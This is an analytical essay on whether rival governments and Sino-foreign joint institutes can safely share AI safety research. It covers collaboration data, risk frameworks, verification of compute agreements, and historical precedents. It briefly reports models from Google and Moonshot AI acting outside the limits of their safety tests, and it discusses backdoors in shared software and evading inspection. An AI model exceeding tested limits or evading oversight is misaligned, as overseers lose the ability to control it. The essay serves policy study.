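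It is unclear whether officials held the promised AI dialogue as a separate meeting in November. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, who proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The accounts of the summit do not mention a working alert line or any shared testing methods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

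Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks probably gave it momentum, because the leaders and their economic officials were meeting often. It also makes the dialogue vulnerable if the trade truce breaks down. Universities have no formal role in the dialogue, although some of the Chinese side's expert advisers work at Tsinghua.

### How often Americans and Chinese write papers together

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than they did twenty years ago, but fewer than the size of their research systems would suggest. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021.

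Gallo and colleagues had to correct for how many international papers each country writes. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. But those 52 were almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5 per cent of Italy's, so France mattered more to Tunisia than to Italy. For each year, the team built random networks in which every country kept, on average, its actual number of partners and joint papers. For each pair of countries, they subtracted the random average from the real number of papers and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the random results vary. A score above 2 means that the pair works together significantly more than chance would predict.

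By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021 and China had them with 17, but the two countries had no significant tie with each other. Their score fell further below the expected level between 2000 and 2021, even as the number of joint papers grew.

The United States and China are both so large that the random networks predict an enormous number of joint papers between them, and they can fall short of that number and still write many papers together. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that they wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than any other two countries, about two and a half times as many as Britain and China, the next pair. The gap may have grown partly because there are more papers, since the same percentage shortfall then produces a more extreme score. Gallo and colleagues tried two other random models,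 and both supported their conclusion.

The two countries began to drift apart in the 2000s, long before the United States put Tianjin University on the Entity List or Congress started writing to university presidents. American restrictions therefore cannot have started the split, though they may have widened it. The data end in 2021, so they don't cover the closures of joint institutes or most of the recent growth in AI safety research.

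France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. A Canadian or French university might therefore find it easier than an American one to bring the two sides together.

Joint institutes make it harder to measure international collaboration by author affiliation. A paper by a professor in Kunshan and a colleague in North Carolina would normally count as American-Chinese collaboration, although both may work within the Duke system. If joint universities did more research, the number of joint papers would rise even if unrelated American and Chinese teams had no new contact.

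Gallo and colleagues do not separate safety papers from other AI research, so their figures cannot show whether safety researchers cooperate more or less than other AI researchers. A few senior people have written together. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio on managing extreme AI risks. Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua advised the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. These works review evidence and recommend policy, which did not require either country to give the other access to its models or laboratories.

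## Which AI safety research can rivals share safely?

Rivals can most safely work together on shared definitions and methods for checking compliance with agreements, because this research draws mostly on knowledge both sides already have. Tests for dangerous abilities are among the riskiest to share, because a good test contains expert knowledge of the danger. Much other safety research is hard to classify as safe or risky, since methods that make an AI system safer often make it more useful too.

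### How safety research raises capability

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and often ignores instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by asking people to compare its answers and then training it to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that models would do what people intend, but it also made the models much more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), the most detailed framework on this subject, cites the method as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning performance gains that come as a side effect.

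Testing can also make models more capable, because testers look for the instructions that bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. A team that wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use test scores to see whether its training is working.

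Knowing what a safeguard detects can help an attacker work out what it may miss. But publishing how it works also lets outsiders find and report weaknesses, so secrecy is not always safer.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic", because the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse a question about bombs can also teach it to refuse a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also give American examples, including Elon Musk's changes to the political answers of the chatbot Grok. They want alignment research to continue, but they want researchers to plan for misuse. If a joint institute developed a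 better way of teaching refusals, it would probably improve both kinds of refusal in Chinese chatbots. The extra harm might be small, because Chinese companies can already train refusals well enough to satisfy the censors.

Some safety methods make a model slightly worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its alignment had a marginal effect on its general abilities. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may also hold back capability, because nobody can make full use of a system they cannot control. A safety method might therefore lower a model's test scores and still lead a company or an army to trust the model with more work.

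### Four risks and four kinds of research

Governments and universities already screen foreign partners, mainly by checking who the partner is and whether the item being shared is on a control list. To judge the research itself, Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any proposed project. They use "cooperation" for both coordination, in which each side pursues a common goal separately, and collaboration, in which the two sides work together.

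Rivals deciding whether to share AI safety research can consider four risks. The first is that the work could advance the world's most capable AI in dangerous directions. The second is that it could help the rival more than one's own side. A discovery that both countries use equally advances the frontier without changing the gap between them, so a leading country might accept that but still refuse to teach its rival something it already knows. The third risk is that the work could reveal secrets about something other than AI. For example, a study of how AI hackers might attack a country's power supply could need a detailed account of its networks. The fourth is that a partner could use the work to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

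Bucknall and colleagues applied these questions to four areas where experts have proposed or begun cooperation. The ratings are their own judgements, not based on measured leaks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
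| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification confirms or refutes a claim about an AI system or its surroundings, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. It is relatively safe to share because confirming a claim does not improve the system, and the parties can agree beforehand what they will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification also benefits from joint work in a way that other research does not, because neither side will readily trust a checking device that the other built alone. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, is riskier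 to share because the proofs can uncover properties that the system's own developers did not know about.

Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as a safety framework for AI companies. Writing one mostly organises what both sides already know, so little can leak. The danger is political, since governments and companies use standards to favour their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues accept that Chinese participants have sometimes done this, but consider it the exception.

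Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also be used to train a harmful model, although each side might notice if the other did this. Evaluations test what a system can do or how safely it behaves. Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid either area. They point out that a test for false or biased answers contains little secret information, and that testing models in many languages needs people from many countries. They do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a project with a poor rating could still be worth doing.

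A case study of the United States and China found that academics cooperated most. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. These figures cover safety papers alone, whereas Gallo and colleagues' study of all AI research did not count them separately. Companies came next, with laboratories such as Microsoft's in Beijing. Governments had done much less, but the paper came out before the summits and incident channel of 2026.

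In the early 1960s, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials could explain these early locks without revealing how the weapons worked. According to research by Jeffrey Ding, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), more complicated safety devices require close technical contact and considerable trust, because each side may expose secrets in explaining them. A form for reporting AI accidents is as easy to share as the early locks, but a tamper-proof device for monitoring AI chips is harder to share because explaining it may expose secrets.

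### How scientists revised the framework in 2026

Each year, Chinese and Western scientists meet at a conference in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used Bucknall and colleagues' work to identify "areas of mutual interest", which it described as results that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead describes them as areas where cooperation poses little risk to the developers involved, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Ben Bucknall, and the steering committee included Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio.

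The 2026 edition is more favourable to tests, listing risk evaluations beside verification and risk-management standards as suitable for cooperation. It also calls better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest that may become critical within months. The risk of sharing such tests has not fallen since Bucknall and colleagues rated it, but the need for them has grown. Several developers now say they cannot rule out a high risk of their models helping someone make a biological weapon, and others are close to publishing similarly capable models for anyone to download. A government that thinks a biological attack is likely has good reason to accept some leakage in return for better warning.

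The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes similar recommendations from a mainly Chinese perspective. Zeng Yi, Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. They advise countries to exchange testing methods and run joint evaluations before trying to recognise each other's results. The report leaves out military AI, the subject on which the two governments trust each other least.

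### What both countries already worry about

Joint research has to be something both sides want, as well as safe to share. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in documents from each country written mainly for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, Party documents and company papers. They excluded international declarations because those address foreigners.

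Researchers who read both languages went through the texts line by line and labeled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed. They adapted the categories from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. Two authors separately rated agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Agreement | Risks | Forms of governance |
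|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users told too little | Using AI for safety; consulting many groups |
| Moderate | Bias; dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity; fragile or unexplainable systems | Model tests; outside audits; registration; labelling AI content |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; disclosure; limits on data and computing power |

China and the United States can list the same risk but worry about different things. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological dangers, but the American ones focus on whether an AI system would make a weapon easier to build. A Chinese state think tank classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese standard mentioned that AI could be used to make chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework treats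 such weapons as a severe risk, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

The weak agreement on computing power complicates the other paper's conclusions. Verification is one of the safest topics to study together, but many of the agreements it would check would limit computing power, on which the two countries' policies differ greatly. Researchers could therefore develop a sound way to check an agreement that neither government wants to sign.

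Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss capabilities relevant to national security, including how to keep advanced AI from criminals and terrorists. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies, and new ideas to track two dialogues. They also warn that the topics two countries agree on may not be the ones they most need to discuss. Their American evidence is now dated because it relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded before the paper appeared.

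### Four projects at a joint institute

The framework rates broad areas, but an institute has to decide about particular projects. It also has to assume that the Chinese state could obtain whatever reaches the Chinese host, and that the foreign partner's government could obtain the foreign partner's side of the work. A project's legal treatment depends on the host and the funder, and even a lawful project can pass on something valuable.

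A shared vocabulary for incident reports would transfer very little technology. Most of the raw material is already public, including a common reporting framework that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published in 2025. The institute would add an agreed translation and evidence that people in both countries apply it the same way. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and staff restore them from a backup an hour later. One country might record an incident and the other a near miss, so officials comparing their totals would misunderstand each other. The institute would write definitions in both languages and test them on invented cases like this one. Governments, companies and hospitals in both countries could then use them.

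There is demand for a common format for reporting AI incidents, since the World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter of 24 countries had stable reporting arrangements. The conference suggests shared fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. Sharing real reports would be riskier than sharing invented ones, because real ones can reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. The team would also have to decide whether a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party has caused an incident. If the first version covered only injury, financial loss and damage to important systems, a foreign university would not have to endorse a censorship rule.

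Sharing a method for checking that a data centre complies with an agreement would transfer more know-how. If two governments capped the computing power used to train any one model, inspectors would need to know how many chips a site holds and whether the owners have added others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find out, including cameras, satellite and infrared images, and visits to confirm that a building matches its declared design. The recipient could therefore learn the general approach from published work, but the institute would add practical skill, such as knowing how often the cameras miss a chip that someone has moved.

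The danger lies in sharing details of a real data centre, such as its security systems, and of the chips inside it. An institute does not need those details to test a method for finding hidden machines. It could fill a room with ordinary computers, have one team hide machines and another look for them, and publish the results. Both governments would learn how well the method worked without showing each other a working data centre. If the project produced software, Bucknall and colleagues would advise developing it in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it hard for either side to plant a backdoor.

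More than 1,300 computer scientists have urged the American government to support an international effort on tools for slowing the most advanced AI development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper's model of two competing firms shows one reason for wanting such tools. When firms can hide their progress for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

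Inspecting data centres could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but a ban on certain kinds of research would need other evidence, such as whistleblower reports and interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

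Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. Whether rivals can safely share such work on an open-weight model is harder to judge, because Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability. The project would give the Chinese partner no new access to the model, since it can already download it. The foreign partner might learn just as much as the Chinese one, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published strong open models.

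The project would teach the host methods for finding the part of a model that produces a behaviour, and skill in using them. That could help a developer correct a fault, improve performance, tighten political censorship or weaken a safeguard. Most established methods are in published papers, so the host could learn them without the foreign partner, though probably more slowly. Based on the framework's four questions, I expect the risk of revealing other secrets to be minimal and the risk of advancing AI capabilities to be minimal to moderate.

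Siddiqui and colleagues found that American texts tend to present interpretability as a tool for governing AI, while Chinese texts more often describe its absence as a built-in problem. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, lists "interpretability risk" among its concerns. A joint project could suit both sides if the partners agree on which behaviour they want to explain. Studying why a model gives false medical advice would help a censor less than studying how it recognises political questions.

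Sharing a test of whether AI models can help make biological weapons would transfer the most dangerous material. The questions and reference answers would reveal which steps experts consider difficult, and the results would reveal which models help with them. A government with its own biologists might learn little from the questions, but a leaked copy could help a less expert group. Some general findings are public. For example, researchers have reported that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at helping to plan laboratory work on viruses. The sensitive questions and answers are usually not public, and collecting scattered facts in one place can help an attacker even when each fact is already published.

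The partners could share the method and write their secret questions separately, as in the earlier worked example on testing hacking ability. One common method, an uplift study, compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, and an institute could develop the statistics for it on a harmless laboratory task. Secure systems might eventually let testers examine a model without copying it or revealing their questions to its developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* considers such systems possible but says that much of the engineering remains. Until they exist, governments should keep the questions, as Siddiqui and colleagues' recommendations imply.

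### Objections and replies

Any list of safe topics may go out of date. Training on human feedback, for example, began largely as safety research and is now a standard way to make a commercial product. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and asks that technical papers include a short assessment of that risk. A joint institute could make such an assessment before each new stage of a project. Repeating it would also help the institute notice when a method is in general use and withholding it no longer protects anything. But reviewers can only assess the uses they foresee, and few people foresaw how much human feedback would improve chatbots.

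The objection also affects the case for sharing safety research on a much larger scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. If the follower also matches the leader's safety research, a 36-month pause that both sides honour cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Both sides also have reason to keep cooperating until about month 25 instead of month 19. These results assume that safety research does not speed up the follower's capability progress. If some of it does, the follower would catch up sooner and the benefit would shrink. The assumption is much more plausible for incident definitions than for training methods.

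Verification research can expose the facilities it is meant to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that many methods need substantial access to data centres, and recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Scher suggests using AI to review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, so that no foreign inspector reads it. That would work only if both sides trusted the AI, which someone might deceive.

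Joint research may also teach a potential cheat what inspectors look for. Keeping the methods secret is a poor solution because a government is unlikely to accept an accusation based on a method it has never examined. An institute can reduce the risk by publishing how a check works while letting inspectors decide when and where to inspect. The risk is greater for devices built into chips, because designing them may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, so a joint institute would do better to begin with cameras and chip counts.

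Others argue there is little left to protect. The 2026 Singapore scientists estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. If a Chinese laboratory would discover a method within a year anyway, withholding it delays the laboratory by a year at most. That weakens the case against sharing ordinary research on how models work. The argument is less persuasive for the unpublished techniques of leading companies, since a few months can matter a lot when models are improving quickly. It does not apply to knowledge about weapons, which is dangerous whichever country has the better AI.

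Strong open models also give the two countries more reason to work together. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls the misuse of open models a shared international interest. One of its priorities is filtering dangerous material out of training data, which it considers the hardest safeguard to undo. Such a filter needs a description of what to remove, which is itself sensitive. Researchers at a joint institute could measure how well filters work by removing a harmless subject, while each country kept its list of dangerous subjects private.

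## Could a joint institute host AI safety work?

A joint institute could host some AI safety work, such as writing shared definitions of AI incidents or testing ways to inspect data centres. But no existing institute meets all the conditions that would make this reasonably safe. In three earlier joint research ventures backed by rival governments, the safeguards mostly held, as far as anyone has proved, but a shift in political attitudes in Washington ended one venture and nearly ended another.

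### Guarding nuclear material, 1994–1999

In July 1994 the US State Department asked the Department of Energy to start exchanges between America's three nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The main Chinese partner was the academy that designs China's warheads. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, had visited a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing that March and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent", he recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The Soviet collapse had just put Russia's plutonium and uranium at great risk, and he wanted to know whether China faced the same danger.

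Officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchange and limited it to subjects such as securing nuclear material, checking treaty compliance and controlling exports. No American money went to China, and each side had to contribute something, according to Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The main project equipped a vault near Beijing. The Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. Either side could refuse a project. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests turned down a joint study of tremors from mining because it feared the data would help outsiders work out the power of past Chinese nuclear tests.

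About six months after the partners demonstrated the vault in 1998, a House committee led by Christopher Cox finished a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs and suggesting that weapons scientists had been meeting without proper controls. Staff at the Livermore laboratory replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that elaborate controls had existed from the beginning. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its programme. But the panel urged Washington to assess the value of laboratory contacts, which could improve nuclear safety. Hecker, who is defending his own laboratory, writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

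China then cut off contact with the American laboratories. A few years later, a Chinese general offered to resume contact if the US government stated in writing that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the exchange never restarted.

The comparison with AI fails because of what the two sides shared. An alarm on a vault doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a better way to make an AI model follow instructions can make the model more useful for almost anything. Governments also own the plutonium, while companies own most advanced AI models and can copy them in minutes. One problem could still recur if an AI laboratory accepted a safety project mainly as a way into other research. A former head of the Chinese academy told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 staff worked on securing nuclear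 material, and that the academy was much more interested in cooperating on basic science.

Some contacts continued outside the official exchange. After moving to Stanford in 2005, Hecker ran workshops with analysts from the Beijing institute that models Chinese warheads. They discussed nuclear terrorism, ways of tracing stolen material and North Korea's weapons. China severely restricted its scientists' foreign travel after 2013, so the group met at the Stanford Center at Peking University, with money from two American foundations. These meetings are the closest precedent for safety work at a joint institute, because a foreign university gave weapons experts a regular place to meet on a Chinese campus. But the participants mainly compared analyses and did not run a laboratory together.

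China and the United States also built a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. In July 2026 it hosted a meeting of Chinese and American experts, according to Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that helped organise it. The experts discussed AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear sites and agreed that people must stay involved in every decision at these sites that uses AI. Thorpe thinks the two countries would find it exceedingly difficult to build such a centre today.

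A partner can also use a jointly built safeguard for another purpose. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) pointed out that China set up its dual-use export controls in the 1990s with American technical help, and now uses them to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

### Sharing inventions in clean energy, from 2009

The US Department of Energy and China's science ministry set up the US-China Clean Energy Research Center in November 2009. Despite its name, it was a set of research groups in both countries, working on cleaner coal, vehicles and energy-saving buildings. Its most unusual feature was a written plan for inventions, which officials from both governments signed in 2011. Partners kept the rights to what they brought. If a jointly funded project produced an invention, participants in both countries could get a non-exclusive licence, which let them use it without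 shutting out others. The plan also set out how to settle disputes, according to *Intellectual Property*, a guide from the centre's buildings group, CERC-BEE. The two governments later signed a similar agreement for a group on water and energy.

By the end of 2015 the centre had launched 15 products, including software for saving energy in buildings. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) could not determine whether that was a good result, because the centre had set few targets. Participants had no serious complaints about how the Department of Energy managed the risks to their inventions, but they were reluctant to share those they had made outside the centre. *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014) found that Americans and Chinese had jointly created very little of the centre's intellectual property. Many participants said the centre's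 intellectual property plan had eased their worries, though few had tested it.

The centre's researchers drafted their first joint agreement on intellectual property only in 2017, for a free online tool that checks a building's energy use, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017). *Gains from Collaborative R&D* reports preliminary findings that many projects combined both countries' strengths, but that the centre as a whole produced less than expected, partly because the two countries' rules on inventions were hard to align. The centre seems to have wound down without a scandal. Its second phase ran from 2016 to 2020, according to WRI's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*, and a 2021 overview from the buildings group gave that year as the end of the group's research programme.

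An AI safety institute could copy the energy plan by settling ownership before work begins. But that plan protected commercial value, and a licence wouldn't stop an army from using a shared AI method. The energy researchers also worked mostly in their own countries, so neither side had to trust the other as a host, as the foreign side would have to at a joint institute.

### A neutral institute in Austria, from 1972

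The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) began as an American idea in 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson wanted to build "bridges" to the Soviet bloc. Scientists from both sides would study problems that all industrial countries shared, such as pollution, energy and hospital management. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes the six years of negotiations that followed. The formal members were scientific bodies rather than governments, so West Germany and the United States could join alongside East Germany without recognising it. The United States and the Soviet Union each paid a third of the budget. The institute was based in Laxenburg, Austria, with an American director and a Soviet official as chair of its council.

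IIASA's founders kept sensitive knowledge out of the institute, which did no secret research and avoided military subjects. The director chose the staff, although for the first few years the Soviets insisted on supplying lists of candidates. Japan and the Eastern bloc wanted national bodies to approve each publication in advance, but the members settled on a printed disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. During the negotiations the Soviets also hinted that the institute should be exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not pursue it.

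Some of the staff probably worked for intelligence agencies. The first director, Howard Raiffa, tolerated them and left his office unlocked, since there was nothing secret inside. McDonald thinks the Eastern agents were mostly watching their own citizens. Even so, a British magazine alleged in 1981 that a Soviet official at the institute was spying on North Sea oil exploration. The official denied it and resigned.

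The Reagan administration then withdrew its support, citing martial law in Poland, Soviet abuse of the institute and poor value for American science. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership in 1983 and raised $1.15 million privately, 57 per cent of that year's dues. The Soviets nearly left too, but stayed and paid their dues. Washington resumed full funding in 1992, according to the Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. McDonald argues that an institute with only two members would have been much less likely to survive those years.

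IIASA avoided strategic subjects, but AI is now one of the main areas of competition between the United States and China. American officials in the 1960s thought teaching the Soviets systems analysis was in everyone's interest, whereas American officials today are trying to slow China's progress in AI. An AI institute that avoided strategic topics would have to leave out much of what safety researchers most want to study.

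### Close them, keep them or use a few

John Moolenaar, Tim Walberg and the staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP want universities to close their joint institutes. Their argument readily applies to AI safety. Joint institutes have contributed almost nothing to the field, and Chinese and foreign safety researchers already meet elsewhere, so closing the institutes would do the field little harm. Keeping them open gives a Chinese host years of close contact with American research.

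Hecker supplies some of the best evidence for this view, though he opposes cutting ties. He believes Chinese nuclear scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised and carried out research. Scientists who returned from the United States brought home good working habits, such as checking computer models against experiments. Publication rules cannot keep such habits from spreading, so a safety programme could strengthen Chinese AI without breaking any rule.

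But most of the people Hecker describes learned these habits at American universities and laboratories, and closing campuses in China would not affect that route. When the nuclear exchange ended, the United States also lost the unprecedented view it had gained of China's weapons complex.

Universities have mostly defended their institutes as ordinary education and science, as Georgia Tech did before it left and Duke still does. Analysts quoted in SCMP's *After US university cuts China ties, experts worry over ‘continued downturn’* warned that cutting such links could eventually hold back America's development. Teaching passes on little knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and many of the students go on to American universities. On this view, a safety programme would endanger a useful campus by bringing in work on cyberattacks and weapons, which would attract congressional investigators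 and perhaps spies.

The Chinese physicist Yang Fujia gave Hecker similar advice in 1994. Yang, who had arranged many of the early contacts between the two countries' weapons scientists, told him to visit either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". Yang later became the founding chancellor of the University of Nottingham Ningbo China. His early work with the weapons programme became well known only after an obituary in 2022. Hecker doesn't suggest that this work affected anything taught in Ningbo, but it shows that a foreign partner may know little about the past of the people it works with.

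A third option is to use a few institutes for safety work under strict conditions. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed exactly this for AI. Hecker wanted something similar for nuclear weapons, with carefully chosen projects between named laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks of sharing different kinds of AI safety research and defend cooperation on some topics, but they don't suggest where it should take place.

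Events in 2026 have strengthened the case. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund just before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, reports that models from Google and from Moonshot AI in Beijing both acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Welch argues that the two governments should build channels before they urgently need them. A joint team could study this kind of failure for months, using models that anyone can download. Its younger members might still know each other twenty years later, when some would be advising their governments. Hecker's workshops included young specialists from both countries for much the same reason.

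The third option is attractive only if an institute can do something the existing channels can't. The energy centre's record is discouraging, because its American and Chinese researchers invented little together despite a good plan and official backing.

### Compared with dialogues and government talks

| | Joint institute | Expert dialogue | Government talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Years, while both partners stay | Occasional meetings, sometimes for decades | Depends on relations between leaders |
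| Technical depth | Can run shared experiments | Mostly discussion | Can order tests, but little public detail so far |
| Candour | Good on methods, poor on politics | Often good in private | Guarded |
| Legal exposure | High | Low if no one shares controlled material | Low, since governments can authorise what they share |
| Protection from politics | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak |

An institute's main advantage is that researchers can work together over a long period. Two researchers who run the same test every week will discover that they count failures differently, which a two-day meeting might never reveal. Government officials could use these details when deciding what should trigger an alert on their planned channel for AI incidents.

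Expert dialogues have survived political crises better. The Cox Report ended the official laboratory exchange but did not affect the Chinese contacts of John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who arranged private meetings. America's National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterparts have also held security meetings for several decades. A dialogue has no campus or students, so its organisers can skip a bad year and start again, whereas an institute that stops for a year loses its staff.

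Private talks are less effective at changing policy. Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory reviewed years of nuclear dialogues with China and concluded, in Hecker's summary, that they helped each side understand the other's terms and fears but led to no lasting policy changes. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on North Korea and thinks his briefings made little difference. An institute would have the same difficulty changing policy unless officials had asked for its results in advance.

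Only governments can decide to share their secrets or make their own commitments, so tests of dangerous AI abilities belong in government talks, where a university has little to add. An institute could do more for the unofficial dialogues. A small team could try out a proposed definition or inspection method in the months between meetings, then present the results at the next one. The host university would only need to lend some offices and let other people choose the questions.

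### Could the staff publish unwelcome findings?

Staff in China could probably publish general warnings about AI, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and several senior Chinese scientists already do. It is less clear whether they could publish a finding that would embarrass someone in particular, such as that a leading Chinese company's new model hides its mistakes from users, or that training it to avoid political subjects also makes it less truthful about medicine. No public case shows what would happen to such a paper at a joint institute.

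The Party's political vetting at state universities is a reason to worry, and even at the more independent NYU Shanghai, some teachers have said they censor themselves.

A joint institute would probably lose its most sensitive studies before they began, when a Chinese partner said that a topic was outside its scope or that the timing was bad. Censors may therefore not need to stop many papers. When the Chinese test institute turned down the mining study, for example, nobody had to suppress any data. Outsiders looking only at published papers would not notice what was missing.

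The institute could reduce this risk by publishing each study's plan before the study starts, so that others would notice if the results never appeared. Each partner could also hold a full copy of the data and have a written right to publish alone, with a disclaimer like IIASA's. These measures would protect the findings better than they would protect the researchers, because a professor in North Carolina could publish without consequences, while a Chinese colleague in Kunshan might have to explain the paper to the university.

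IIASA's history suggests that a neutral host helps. Soviet scholars began publicly discussing the theories of the economist Nikolai Kondratieff, which Stalin had condemned in the 1930s, at an IIASA conference in 1983. Even there, some subjects were off limits at first. The institute's council rejected a 1974 proposal to work on Law of the Sea questions because it was too political. Raiffa recalled in a 1992 talk that the Soviet chairman also kept population off the programme, calling it "a capitalist problem, not a communist problem". A few years later the Soviets complained that it was missing.

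American institutions can also dislike a finding. A US company might object to a joint paper on weaknesses in its model, and a university under investigation might prefer not to publish any joint paper. The Bush administration refused to describe the nuclear exchange as "beneficial," which limited the conclusions officials could put on paper.

### Could American staff take part without risking their grants?

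Under present rules, an American professor could lawfully join an open safety project at a joint institute if the Chinese partner were not on any of the U.S. government's lists. If the partner were listed, the professor could not use Pentagon or National Science Foundation money for the work.

The larger risk is that the rules will change. The Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list in July 2026, so a partner that is acceptable now may not be next year. A law like the SAFE Research Act, which Congress dropped in 2025, could count past collaborations against researchers. A young researcher might reasonably refuse to join a project that is legal now but could lose them a grant in 2030. The June 2026 bills would penalise universities for taking Chinese government money for AI research, so an institute that relied on a Chinese city for funding would be a poor base for safety work.

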